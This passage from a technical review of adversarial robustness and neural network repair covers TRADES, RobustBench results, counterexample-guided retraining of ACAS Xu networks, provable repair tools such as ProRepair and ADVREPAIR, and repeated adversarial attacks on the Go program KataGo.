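The ordinary CIFAR10 network on RobustBench has a natural error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$ of 5.22% and a boundary error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$ of 94.78%. Bartoldson and colleagues' network has a natural error of 6.32% and a boundary error of 19.97%.

TRADES, the training method that Zhang and colleagues built on this formula, has a term for each part:

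$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\,L\bigl(f_\theta(x), y\bigr) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\max_{\delta \in S} L\bigl(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x+\delta)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

As in the loss for helper-based training, the first term rewards right answers on the originals and the second penalises changes of answer under attack. The second term doesn't use the label, so a network that misclassifies an original image can satisfy it by giving the same wrong answer after the attack. The weight $1/\lambda$ in TRADES controls the balance between the two errors, which the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues has no setting for. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with robust accuracy measured against PGD.

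| Weight $1/\lambda$ | CIFAR10, clean | CIFAR10, robust | Handwritten digits, clean | Handwritten digits, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 | 99.41 | 91.09 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 | 99.28 | 94.75 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 | 99.24 | 95.57 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 | 99.16 | 95.65 |

On CIFAR10, increasing the weight from 0.1 to 1 raised robust accuracy by 18.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.3. Increasing it from 1 to 5 raised robust accuracy by only 6.0 more points and lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3. On the digits, increasing the weight across the whole range lowered clean accuracy by a quarter of a point. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports the same pattern on CIFAR10 for a different method with its own trade-off setting.

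This trade-off occurs within a single method, and changing the method can improve both clean and robust accuracy. With a weight of 1 and a larger network, TRADES reached 88.64% clean accuracy and 49.14% robust accuracy, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for Mądry and colleagues' method under the same attack.

Zhang and colleagues also give an example in which inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and the class alternates from one strip of width $\epsilon$ to the next. A classifier that labels every strip correctly has a natural error of 0%, but its robust error is 100% because every input lies within $\epsilon$ of the other class. A classifier that always predicts $+1$ has a natural error and a robust error of 50%. As $1/\lambda$ grows, TRADES moves from the first classifier towards the second. In this example, however, a permitted change can move an input into the other class, so the label it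 keeps from the original input is often wrong.

### Are the classes too close together?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, deny the premise that the classes overlap within the permitted changes. If any two images of different classes differ by at least $2r$ in some pixel, some classifier is right on every image under any change of up to $r$ per pixel. It gives each input the class of the nearest possible original image. An altered image is at most $r$ from its original, so it is at least $2r - r = r$ from every original image of another class.

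They measured these distances in four standard collections, as a share of the range from black to white:

| Images | Usual attack limit | Smallest distance between classes, within the training images | Smallest distance, test images to training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| House numbers | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| CIFAR10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| Part of ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

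Apart from a few duplicated or very noisy images, the classes are more than twice the attack limit apart. The task Tsipras and colleagues constructed differs because its strong feature is sometimes wrong and the normal distributions of its weak features overlap.

However, distances between images in a collection don't show how far apart the classes really are. When Tramèr and colleagues altered digits by up to 0.3 per pixel, people gave 21 of 100 a new label, even though a separation of 0.737 between digits suggests that changes of that size are safe. The nearest-image classifier would keep the original labels for those 21, and most people would call it wrong. The measurements therefore rule out direct contradictions between the images in a collection, but they don't prove that the permitted changes preserve the class.

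A robust classifier can also exist without being learnable. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of two-class tasks, each with a classifier that has 100% robust accuracy. A learning program can always reach 100% clean accuracy, because the sign of one feature gives the class in every task. But no program averages even 51% robust accuracy over the family, which would be barely better than guessing.

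Yang and colleagues attribute the remaining loss of accuracy to the training methods. Their adversarially trained CIFAR10 network correctly classified 99.84% of the training images, and 93.45% of them under attack. On test images, the figures were 83.51% and 43.51%. An ordinary network's clean accuracy fell much less, from 100% on training images to 93.81% on test images.

Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, narrowed the gap. On house numbers, it raised the clean accuracy of a TRADES network from 91.85% to 94.10% and its robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. An ordinary network with dropout still had higher clean accuracy, at 96.66%. The gains were smaller on CIFAR10, where adding dropout to plain adversarial training raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered robust accuracy by 0.4 points.

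### Too few examples

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) argues that the loss of ordinary accuracy would not persist with unlimited data. If people can classify the altered images as easily as the originals, an accurate and robust classifier must exist. The paper shows that adversarial training can still lower accuracy when examples are scarce, even if every label is correct.

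Here is a version of their example with numbers. The true rule is $y = x_1 + x_3$, and the only training example is $(0, 0, 1)$, with answer 1. Many sets of weights fit it, and a method that chooses the smallest gives $(0, 0, 1)$, which gives $x_1$ no weight. If we add the example $(1, 1, 0)$ with its correct answer, also 1, the smallest weights that fit both examples are $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 1)$, so the model now relies partly on the irrelevant $x_2$. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ vary independently around zero, with average squares of 1 and 9, the added example raises the mean squared error from 1 to $(1 + 9)/4 = 2.5$.

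No two labels conflict, and the model can represent the true rule. But there are too few examples to determine that rule, and adding the new one makes the model's estimate of it worse. A third example, such as $(1, 0, 0)$ with answer 1, would determine all the weights and reduce the error to zero.

On CIFAR10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy between adversarial and ordinary training shrank with more labelled images. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) had already described such a gap shrinking with more examples. Tsipras and colleagues found almost the reverse, with adversarial training raising clean accuracy when training images were scarce, especially on handwritten digits, and lowering it when they were plentiful.

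The two findings may be compatible. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Min and others that, for small attacks, the gap first widens with more data, then narrows, and disappears with unlimited data. With attacks large enough to change the true answer, a trade-off remains however much data there is.

Labelled images are expensive, but unlabelled ones can serve much the same purpose. Robust self-training has three steps:

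1. Train an ordinary network on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label a large set of unlabelled images.
3. Train a new network adversarially on both sets.

Raghunathan and colleagues tried this on CIFAR10 with 500,000 unlabelled images. The table shows clean accuracy, then accuracy against a 20-step gradient attack, both in per cent.

| Training | Labelled images only | With unlabelled images |
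|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2, 0.8 | 96.4, 0.3 |
| Adversarial | 87.3, 45.8 | 91.8, 58.5 |
| TRADES | 84.0, 55.4 | 89.7, 63.1 |

The extra half a million unlabelled images also help ordinary training, so the fair comparison is within each column. With the extra images, the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training falls from 7.9 points to 4.6, and the loss with TRADES falls from 11.2 to 6.7, a reduction of about 40% in both cases.

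The labels from the first network don't have to be very accurate. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) found that 8,000 labelled images plus the unlabelled ones gave about the same robust accuracy as the best method trained on all of CIFAR10's labels. The final network was slightly more accurate on clean images than the first network.

### Attacks that help ordinary accuracy

Some adversarial training raises clean accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues tested attacks that rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about a tenth of its size. For each training image, they generated ten altered versions and trained the network on the one it handled worst. This raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0% and robust accuracy from 0.2% to 73.9%. Adding unlabelled images raised them further, to 95.8% and 75.1%.

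These results contradict the premise that a network must give up useful information to resist an attack. Objects in ordinary photographs are often slightly tilted or off-centre, so a classifier benefits from ignoring such changes even if nobody attacks it. Ordinary photographs do not, however, contain small changes to each pixel in the most harmful direction. The effect that Tsipras and colleagues saw with few training images has a similar explanation, since the altered images acted as extra data.

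### Where the benchmarks stand

The table compares networks on the RobustBench leaderboards. On the 0 to 255 scale, attacks could change each pixel by up to 8 for CIFAR10 and up to 4 for ImageNet.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR10, Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR10, TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| CIFAR10, Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
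| CIFAR10, mixture of an ordinary and a robust network | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| ImageNet, most robust network | 78.80% | 62.12% |

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the source of the ImageNet figures, compares 186 robust networks with ordinary ones. Ordinary networks of the same designs as the robust ImageNet entries have a median clean accuracy of 83.12%, and the best ordinary ImageNet classifier of any design reaches 91.00%.

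The ImageNet leader's reported robust accuracy may be too high because the model includes an add-on that dampens small variations in the network's inner values. When researchers attached the same add-on to Bartoldson and colleagues' CIFAR10 network, the network scored 75.28% against AutoAttack but only 73.10% against an attack adapted to the add-on, which is less than it scored without the add-on.

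Bunzel compares only those robust networks for which he could find an ordinary network of exactly the same design. He calculates an average loss of clean accuracy of 7.9 points on CIFAR10, 8.5 on ImageNet, and 14.0 on CIFAR100, which is similar to CIFAR10 but has 100 classes. On CIFAR10 with $\ell_2$ attacks, which are weaker at the usual limit, the loss is 4.0 points. *PRBench* (2025) reports an example from CIFAR100 in which ordinary training scored 79.43% on clean images and training with PGD scored 61.11%.

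These averages are approximate, because Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from published papers and model collections that used different training procedures. The averages also include old and weak methods. Robust ImageNet networks published in 2019 averaged 62.56% ordinary accuracy, and those from 2024 averaged 77.35%. Bunzel notes that the newest RobustBench entry dates from 2024, so the leaderboards may lag behind current methods.

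None of these figures measures regressions, because a leaderboard lists each network without the network it replaced. Yang and colleagues also warn that accuracy averaged over all classes can hide errors in a rare class.

RobustBench shows how the amount of data and the size of the network affect the loss of ordinary accuracy. The table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy, in per cent, on CIFAR10 for networks trained with two amounts of synthetic images. The two columns come from different methods, so the amount of data explains only part of the difference between them.

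| Network | 1 million synthetic images | 100 million synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Small (PreActResNet-18) | 83.53, 56.66 | 87.35, 58.50 |
| Medium (WideResNet-28-10) | 87.33, 60.73 | 87.50, 63.38 |
| Large (WideResNet-70-16) | 88.54, 64.20 | 88.74, 66.10 |

Clean accuracy is 3.8 points higher in the second column for the small network, but only 0.2 points higher for the other two. The quality of the synthetic images seems to matter more than their number. With 20 million images from a better generator, a medium network reached 92.44% clean accuracy and 67.31% robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million images and an even larger network to reach the top of the leaderboard.

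### The price in computing time

Adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training, according to Zhang and colleagues. Each step of the attack adds a gradient calculation, so training against $K$ steps takes about $K+1$ times as long, or about 8 times for the 7-step attack of Mądry and colleagues and 11 times for the 10-step attack in TRADES.

Training against a single-step attack reduces the compute needed to about twice that of ordinary training. On RobustBench, Wong and Rice's single-step network has a robust accuracy of 43.21%, less than a point below that of Mądry and colleagues' network. Its clean accuracy is 3.8 points lower, though it is also a smaller network.

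Adversarial training takes longer with larger networks and more training images, and a developer may have to repeat it whenever someone discovers a new kind of attack. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen propose a faster repair that leaves the trained parameters unchanged. Their program searches for short formulas to replace a few of the numbers passed to the network's last layers, for instance by setting one feature to the sum of another feature and a constant. The search takes a few hours, compared with several days for adversarial training.

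On average, this raised robust accuracy by 40 points and lowered clean accuracy by about 1 point. But the attacker in these tests could only submit images and see the network's scores. PGD also uses the network's gradients, which makes it a stronger attack, so these gains can't be compared with the leaderboard figures.

### Telling the causes apart

How to recover lost clean accuracy depends on why it was lost. If the network had too few training examples, it does well on its training images but much worse on new ones, as Yang and colleagues' CIFAR10 network did. In that case, more labelled or unlabelled data should help.

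A network that is too small for adversarial training does badly even on its training images. Yang and colleagues trained a small digit classifier using TRADES with a weight of 6, and it was right on 97.50% of training images and 97.54% of test images. The same network reached 99.20% on test images with ordinary training. A larger network lost no accuracy on the same data, scoring 99.59% with TRADES and 99.51% with ordinary training.

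Sometimes the data and the network are adequate but the update overshoots. In the hand-worked repair, one step broke a point that other weights would have classified correctly. Overshooting is the likely cause if a different training method recovers clean accuracy with the same data and network. One such method is Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's helper examples, which keep the boundary from moving too far. RobustBench lists a small network trained with them and 1 million synthetic images at 86.86% clean and 57.09% robust accuracy, compared with 83.53% and 56.66% for the small network in the table above, which has the same design and number of synthetic images. On the medium network, the gain in clean accuracy is only 0.8 points. The methods may differ in other ways, so this is suggestive evidence that overshooting lowers the clean accuracy of small networks by a few points.

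However, more data, larger networks and more careful training can't remove a true conflict between labels. If permitted changes can turn images from two classes into the same image, the developer has to lower the attack limit or change the labels. Some conflict probably exists on CIFAR10, since people rejected the original images' labels for over a quarter of the attacked images that Bartoldson and colleagues' network misclassified. But such conflict can't explain most of the clean accuracy that early robust networks lost, because later ones recovered most of it at the same attack limit.

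The remaining loss of accuracy could arise because a robust network has to do without clues like the weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' task, which are useful on ordinary images but easy for an attacker to reverse. They suggest that ordinary networks rely on clues that people ignore, which may be why these networks beat people on some benchmarks. To measure the loss from giving up such clues, researchers would need to compare Bartoldson and colleagues' network with an ordinary one of the same size, trained on the same 300 million synthetic images. The only ordinary network on the CIFAR10 leaderboard is much smaller.

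## Whether repeated retraining ends in a correct network

Each round of retraining produces a new network, which may fail on inputs that the old one handled correctly. A developer would like to know whether the rounds ever end and, if they do, whether the last network is correct.

Boetius and colleagues study an idealised version of the loop:

1. Among all parameters $\theta$ that satisfy the requirement on the counterexamples collected so far, choose those with the lowest performance cost $J(\theta)$. In the first round there are no counterexamples yet.
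2. Run a verifier to find the input on which the resulting network violates the requirement most.
3. If there is a violation, add that input to the list and return to step 1. If there is none, stop.

If this loop stops, the resulting network is correct and has the lowest loss of any correct network. It is correct because the verifier has just proved that it meets the requirement on every input. It has the lowest loss of any network that satisfies the finite list, and every correct network satisfies that list. Training usually finds only a local minimum, where no small change to the parameters lowers the loss while still satisfying the list. In that case, the same argument shows that no correct network with nearby parameters has a lower loss.

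Whether the loop stops is a harder question. The answer depends on the model, the set of inputs and which counterexample the search returns.

### Models for which the loop must stop

In a linear model, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. If the requirement is also linear, such as an upper limit on the output, the score $f(\mathrm{net}_\theta(x))$ changes at a constant rate in any direction, so the lowest score over a box of permitted inputs is at a corner. Once a corner is on the list, every later model satisfies the requirement there, so it can't be a counterexample again. A box with $n$ inputs has $2^n$ corners, so the loop stops after at most $2^n$ counterexamples, or 32 for five inputs.

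The same holds for a single ReLU neuron and for a linear classifier. As one input increases and the others stay fixed, the output of such a model either never falls or never rises. From any worst input, we can therefore move each coordinate in turn to a limit that does not raise the score, ending at a corner that is just as bad.

Boetius and colleagues used this result to repair small linear models that predict where a record sits in a sorted database. These models have one input, so each requirement needs checking at only two points, and a standard solver can find the best repair without repeated retraining. With an error limit of 100, 72% of the models met the requirement after the solver's repair, compared with 58% and 30% for two programs that retrain on counterexamples. The solver finds a repair whenever one exists, so the other 28% could not have met the requirement with any weights.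 The two retraining programs failed to repair some models that could be repaired.

### How the loop can run for ever

In a network with several layers, the worst input can lie anywhere inside the box, and it moves when the weights change, so counting corners no longer helps show that repeated retraining ends in a correct network.

If the inputs are unbounded, the loop may never stop. Boetius and colleagues prove this with a network that has one parameter $\theta$ and two outputs, $\max(0, -\theta)$ and $\max(0, \theta - x)$. The outputs must add up to at least 1 for every real number $x$, and the loop minimizes the first output, $J$. Suppose it starts at $\theta = 0$, where $J = 0$. The input $x = 0$ is a counterexample, and $\theta = 1$ fixes it with $J$ still 0. Now $x = 1$ fails, so $\theta$ becomes 2, then $x = 2$ fails, and so on. Setting $\theta = -1$ would satisfy the requirement for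 every $x$ with $J = 1$, but the loop never reaches it, because any finite list of counterexamples has a solution with $J = 0$.

Most requirements do limit the inputs, so $x$ can't grow without bound like this. Boetius and colleagues could neither prove nor disprove that the loop always stops for ordinary networks with bounded inputs.

They showed that bounded inputs are not enough when the search returns any counterexample rather than the worst one, as most verifiers do to save time. In their example, the network's output is $\theta - x$, which must not be negative for any $x$ between 0 and 1, and the repair minimizes $|\theta|$. The best correct parameter is therefore $\theta = 1$. If the repair starts from $\theta = 0$ and the search returns the worst counterexample, $x = 1$, where the output is $-1$, the smallest change that fixes it is to set $\theta = 1$, and the repair is complete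 after one round.

Suppose instead that in round $N$ the search returns

$$x_N = \frac12 - \frac{1}{N+2}.$$

The first counterexample is $1/6$, and the smallest change that fixes it sets $\theta = 1/6$. The next is $1/4$, which gives a negative output because it is larger than the current $\theta$, so retraining moves $\theta$ to $1/4$. The third counterexample moves it to 0.3, the tenth to 0.417 and the hundredth to 0.490. $\theta$ keeps increasing towards $1/2$ without ever reaching it, and the network continues to fail on every input above $1/2$.

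This example depends on each repair doing only the minimum required. If every repair had to give each listed counterexample a score of at least 0.01, $\theta$ would rise by more than 0.01 per round, and the loop would end within 100 rounds regardless of which counterexamples the search returned.

The same reasoning extends to ordinary networks with bounded inputs if their parameters are also bounded. Let $\delta$ be the minimum score that every repaired network must have on the listed counterexamples, and suppose that changing each parameter by at most $t$ changes the score on any input by at most $Kt$. Each network in the sequence scores below zero on the counterexample that the verifier found for it, and every later network scores at least $\delta$ on that counterexample. Any two networks in the sequence must therefore differ by more than $\delta/K$ in some parameter. If each of the $p$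 parameters is confined to a range of width $W$, the sequence can contain at most about $(WK/\delta)^p$ networks, so the loop must stop, either with a correct network or because step 1 has no solution.

This result doesn't settle the question that Boetius and colleagues left open, because their loop has no safety margin and no limits on the parameters. The bound also has little practical value. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, so even if $WK/\delta$ were only 2, the maximum number of rounds would have about 4,000 digits. The number of rounds a repair actually takes has to be measured by experiment.

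### Worst or arbitrary counterexamples in practice

Boetius and colleagues compared two versions of the same verifier, one that stops at the first counterexample and one that continues until it has found the worst one. They repaired 34 ACAS Xu networks, a digit classifier on 50 sets of 25 images, and some much smaller networks.

On the digit and ACAS Xu networks, using the worst counterexamples usually led to a repair in fewer rounds, but finding them took so long that repair with arbitrary counterexamples was faster in most cases. On the small networks, the difference in time was rarely more than 30 seconds. Some repairs failed, but the endless retraining in the $\theta - x$ example was not a practical obstacle. This is unsurprising, since the example needs a search that returns an unhelpful counterexample every time.

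On the digit classifier, starting with a gradient attack and calling the verifier only when the attack found nothing more was often even faster. The attack was about ten times as fast as the verifier and could find larger violations. However, the verifier's first run often found counterexamples that the attack had missed, so the repair was not yet complete and needed several more rounds.

### Retraining the aircraft networks

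For step 1 of the loop, these experiments used a method from *SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021). Their main test was ACAS Xu, which consists of 45 networks. Each covers a different combination of the previous advisory and the time left before two aircraft lose vertical separation. A network takes five numbers describing the distance, angles and speeds of the aircraft and computes a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

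Most of the 45 networks violate one particular requirement. If the other aircraft is more than 55,947 feet (about 17 km) away and much slower, "clear of conflict" must never have the highest score, which would make it the least advised option. With $y_1$ as the score for "clear of conflict", the requirement is

$$f(y) = \max(y_2, y_3, y_4, y_5) - y_1 \ge 0.$$

SpecRepair searches for inputs that make $f$ as low as possible, using a general optimisation program. It then retrains the network on the sum of the ordinary loss and a penalty for each counterexample $x_i$:

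$$\text{loss}(\theta) + \sum_i \mu_i \max\bigl(0,\, -f(\mathrm{net}_\theta(x_i))\bigr).$$

If "clear of conflict" scores 20 and the highest of the others scores 18, then $f = -2$ and the penalty is $2\mu_i$. Each weight $\mu_i$ starts at 1. If the network still fails on a counterexample after a round of training, SpecRepair doubles that counterexample's weight and trains again, until the network is correct on every counterexample on the list. SpecRepair then searches for new ones. When it finds none, a verifier checks the network, and if the verifier finds a counterexample, the process starts again. Usually the verifier has to run only once.

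Like the penalty for the robot arm, this penalty needs no corrected labels, but the ordinary loss needs labelled examples. The original training data is not public, so Bauer-Marquart and colleagues used the original network's answers on random inputs as labels, and measured how often the repaired network gave the same advisory. They compared SpecRepair with three earlier tools. nRepair sends violating inputs to a modified copy of the network, DL2 adds the requirement to the training loss but does not check the result, and minimal modification uses a verifier to compute new weights.

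| Method | Repaired, out of 36 cases | Same advisory as the original | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecRepair | 28 | 99.5% | 573 s |
| nRepair | 29 | 87.6% | 10 s |
| DL2 | 3 | 93.4% | 10,841 s |
| Minimal modification | 0 | | 10,832 s |

SpecRepair reached the three-hour time limit in six cases, and in two the verifier could not determine whether the network was correct. Retraining kept much more of the original behaviour than nRepair did, but took far longer.

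The proofs cover a single restriction on one advisory, in encounters with distant, slow aircraft. The repaired networks may still give bad advice elsewhere, and a proof about individual advisories does not show that the aircraft stay apart over a whole flight. The 99.5% figure comes from random inputs, which are not typical encounters, and it does not show which network is right where the two disagree.

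Requirements become harder to meet as they accumulate. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues also repaired a digit classifier with 97.8% accuracy so that its answer provably stayed the same when the pixels of chosen images changed by up to 0.03. With one image at a time, all 100 repairs succeeded and the median accuracy afterwards was 96.0%. With ten images, all ten repairs succeeded but accuracy fell to 93.1%. With 25, three of the four repairs succeeded. The digit collection contains 70,000 images, so proving robustness for ten of them, while losing almost five points of accuracy, falls far short of making the classifier robust.

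Their paper also states that the worst counterexamples led to more successful repairs than the first ones found, but gives no figures. The later comparison by Boetius and colleagues is better evidence on this point.

### Solving for new weights

Instead of retraining the network, a program can identify which weights cause the errors and calculate new values for them. *NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) does this one layer at a time and illustrates the method with a network of two inputs and two classes.

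A certain neuron in the second layer is off (its weighted sum is zero or less) for every input that the network correctly puts in class 0, but it is on for one misclassified input. The sum for that input is $5 + 2.75w$, where $w$ is the weight on one incoming connection. At the current $w = -1.5$, the sum is 0.875. To switch the neuron off, $w$ must be at most about $-1.82$. The solver also receives constraints that keep the neuron off for inputs the network already classifies correctly, and it returns $w = -1.9$. The sum becomes $-0.225$, and the network now classifies the input correctly.

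NNrepair needs very few examples: for repairs to the last layer, Usman and colleagues started with five failures and five correct answers per class. The gains against adversarial images were correspondingly small. On digits, accuracy under a single-step attack rose from 28.4% to 38.8%, while clean accuracy fell by 3.1 points. On CIFAR10, accuracy under attack rose by only 0.3 points. Adding more correctly classified ordinary images to the constraints reduced the loss of clean accuracy but weakened the repair.

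Other methods extend the calculation to prove that a network is correct on a whole region. In a ReLU network, once we fix which neurons are on, the output is a linear function of the input. APRNN, a leading example, forces the network to have the same neurons on at every corner of a box. The network is then linear throughout the box, so checking the corners is enough, for the same reason that the loop stops for linear models. But a box can have so many corners that the repair takes a lot of time and memory. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis and Property Refinement* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a repair in which 16 inputs vary involves 65,536 corners and takes over 10,000 seconds and 200 GB of memory. In the paper's tests on digits, APRNN also lowered accuracy by up to 20 points.

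The program ProRepair uses a verifier's approximate bounds to estimate the worst input in a region, repairs the network there, and checks the region again. It splits the region only if this check fails, cutting it in two along the input variable that contributes most to the uncertainty, and then repeats the process on both halves. It stops when there are more than 10,000 pieces, which leaves open whether the loop would eventually end without that limit.

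ProRepair repaired all 36 of the ACAS Xu networks that Ma and colleagues tested, in 1 to 21 seconds each, while APRNN repaired eight. ProRepair needed 22 to 445 pieces per network. It clearly improves on SpecRepair's success rate and speed, although the two sets of 36 cases are not identical. Ma and colleagues report success and time but not how closely the repaired networks match the originals, so the regressions are harder to compare.

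Image classifiers remain difficult because they have many more inputs. When Ma and colleagues let all 784 pixels of a digit vary by up to 0.001, ProRepair succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts, but the usual attack on digits can change each pixel by 0.3, 300 times as much. On CIFAR10, ProRepair succeeded in all 50 attempts when 20 of an image's 3,072 numbers could vary, but in only 41 of 50 when 160 could. Ma and colleagues attribute this drop to the verifier, whose bounds become too loose in larger regions.

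### Patches

*ADVREPAIR* (Chi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) keeps the original network's weights fixed and trains a small network, or patch, for each image on which an attack succeeded. For any input within the attack limit of that image, the program adds the patch's output to the original network's. The patch's training loss is a verifier's upper bound on how far a wrong class could outscore the right one anywhere in that region. When the bound drops to zero, the patched network is provably correct there.

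The table compares methods on a digit classifier with 1,000 adversarial images to fix and an attack limit of 0.05. PRDNN is another method that solves for new weights, and TRADES is the adversarial training method with separate terms for accuracy and robustness.

| Method | Adversarial images fixed | Loss of ordinary accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 71.9% | 0.1 points | 108 s |
| PRDNN | 100% | 1.9 points | 4,139 s |
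| APRNN | 100% | 28.0 points | 5,499 s |
| ADVREPAIR | 100% | 0.0 points | 1,033 s |

With a limit of 0.3, TRADES fixed 4.8% of the images. The test puts adversarial training at a disadvantage, because the method normally uses the whole training set. Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier, trained on all 60,000 images, resisted about 90% of attacks at that limit. Still, the comparison shows that retraining is a poor choice when a developer has only a few hundred failures and no other data.

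For inputs outside the repaired regions, ADVREPAIR adds ten patches that belong to similar images of the same class. There is no proof for these inputs. The program also chooses the patches based on the original image and keeps them when an attacker alters it. A deployed network receives only the altered image, so it would first have to detect the attack and recover the right class. Chi and colleagues point to a separate detection method for this. For large image classifiers, ADVREPAIR works on the values in a later layer and estimates their range by sampling, so there is no proof even inside the repaired regions.

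### Whether a fix spreads to similar failures

A patch that applied only to known failures would be a look-up table. To test whether repairs extend further, Ma and colleagues repaired a digit classifier on 100 corrupted images and then measured its accuracy on other images with the same corruption. They did this for 15 corruptions, including fog, blur and rotation. The table shows the averages for one network. REASSURE adds a patch for each failure.

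| Method | Ordinary images | Other corrupted images | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 96.3% | 75.3% | |
| REASSURE | 96.3% | 75.4% | 1,921 s |
| PRDNN | 93.8% | 76.7% | 5 s |
| APRNN | 93.4% | 80.3% | 100 s |
| ProRepair | 95.6% | 88.1% | 2 s |

All four methods fixed the network's errors on all 100 images they were given. REASSURE caused no regressions, but it fixed almost no errors on other images. ProRepair's fixes generalized best, especially for fog, where accuracy on new images rose from 23.2% to 81.9%.

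Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to which layers each method changes. PRDNN and APRNN alter the last few layers, which choose a class from the features that earlier layers extract. ProRepair keeps those last layers fixed. It finds a small box of feature values, all of which the last layers assign to the right class, then adjusts the early layers until the failing image's features move into the box. Images with the same corruption tend to have similar features, so their features move too.

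How well a repair carries over to other inputs varies a great deal with the defect. Ma and colleagues also repaired networks with backdoors, where someone has tampered with the training data so that a small pattern in the image triggers a wrong answer. After a repair on 50 such images, with a guarantee that covered only those 50, the network correctly classified between 29% and 98% of other images with the same pattern, depending on the dataset and the type of pattern.

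Methods without guarantees can work on a wider range of networks. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, estimate how much each layer and neuron contributes to the wrong answers, then use an evolutionary search to try new weights for the worst few. They report that accuracy typically falls by less than 2%. In their backdoor example, they find the faulty neurons by comparing the network with a clean version, which an owner who needs a repair may not have.

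### Repeated repair of Go programs

None of these experiments tests what happens when a determined attacker keeps looking for new failures after each repair. The best evidence comes from the board game Go. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines a neural network with a search through possible moves and plays far better than any human. Its developer measures the search in visits, and 64 visits per move are enough for superhuman play.

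In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It found what they call the cyclic attack, in which the attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then captures the ring, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe. The attacker won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, although human amateurs can easily learn to defend against the attack.

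Go should be a favourable case for repair. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that an attacker can only make legal moves, and that playing well against attackers does not conflict in principle with playing well in general. Corrected answers are also easy to produce, since the program can play on from a difficult position until one side wins.

KataGo's developer began repairing it in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from cyclic positions, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. The original attacker soon stopped winning. But new attackers, most of them trained further from the old one, kept succeeding:

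| KataGo version | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the repair | Original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic, retrained again | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |

The gift attack exposed a new kind of failure, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and the rules then forbid it to recapture. Training this attacker took 6% as much computation as training KataGo. The developer added positions from the gift attack and the latest cyclic attack to the training games in February 2024, before the May version. More search helps the defender. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the cyclic attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 version, but only 27% when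 KataGo used 65,536 visits.

Tseng and colleagues then ran the full loop themselves for nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the new KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself. Each new version of KataGo beat the attacker it had trained against in over 95% of games at 256 visits, and it also kept beating the earlier attackers.

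Retraining did not stop attackers from finding new failures. The ninth attacker won 42% of games against the final version at 65,536 visits, after training with about a quarter as much computation as the defender. A separate attacker, which had not trained against the intermediate versions, used less than 5% of the defender's computation and won 81% of games at 512 visits. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the repair offered some protection against a new attacker.

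The attacker did poorly in three of the nine rounds, but the ninth attacker beat all the earlier versions of KataGo, including the three from those rounds. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the unsuccessful attackers had got stuck during training. A long or fruitless search may therefore not mean that few failures remain, and the same caution applies to the rising search times for the road-scene detector.

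All nine attackers used some form of the cyclic attack, but the rings differed in size, position and the shape of the group inside. A person would see these as minor variations with the same defence, but KataGo had to learn them more or less one by one. Tseng and colleagues tested whether the type of network caused the weakness by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a different design from KataGo's, and cyclic attacks beat that too. They suspect the cause is training a program mainly against itself, which gives it little experience of opponents who play differently.

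*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* suggested that with much more adversarial training, attacks might take too much computation to find, since each retrained attacker needed more computation for the same gain. The nine rounds do not rule this out. A Go board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, so there are at most $3^{361}$ arrangements, or about $10^{172}$. The number of failures is therefore finite, but a repair that fixes one variation at a time could not realistically fix them all.

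## Failures found in the running system and labelled one decision at a time

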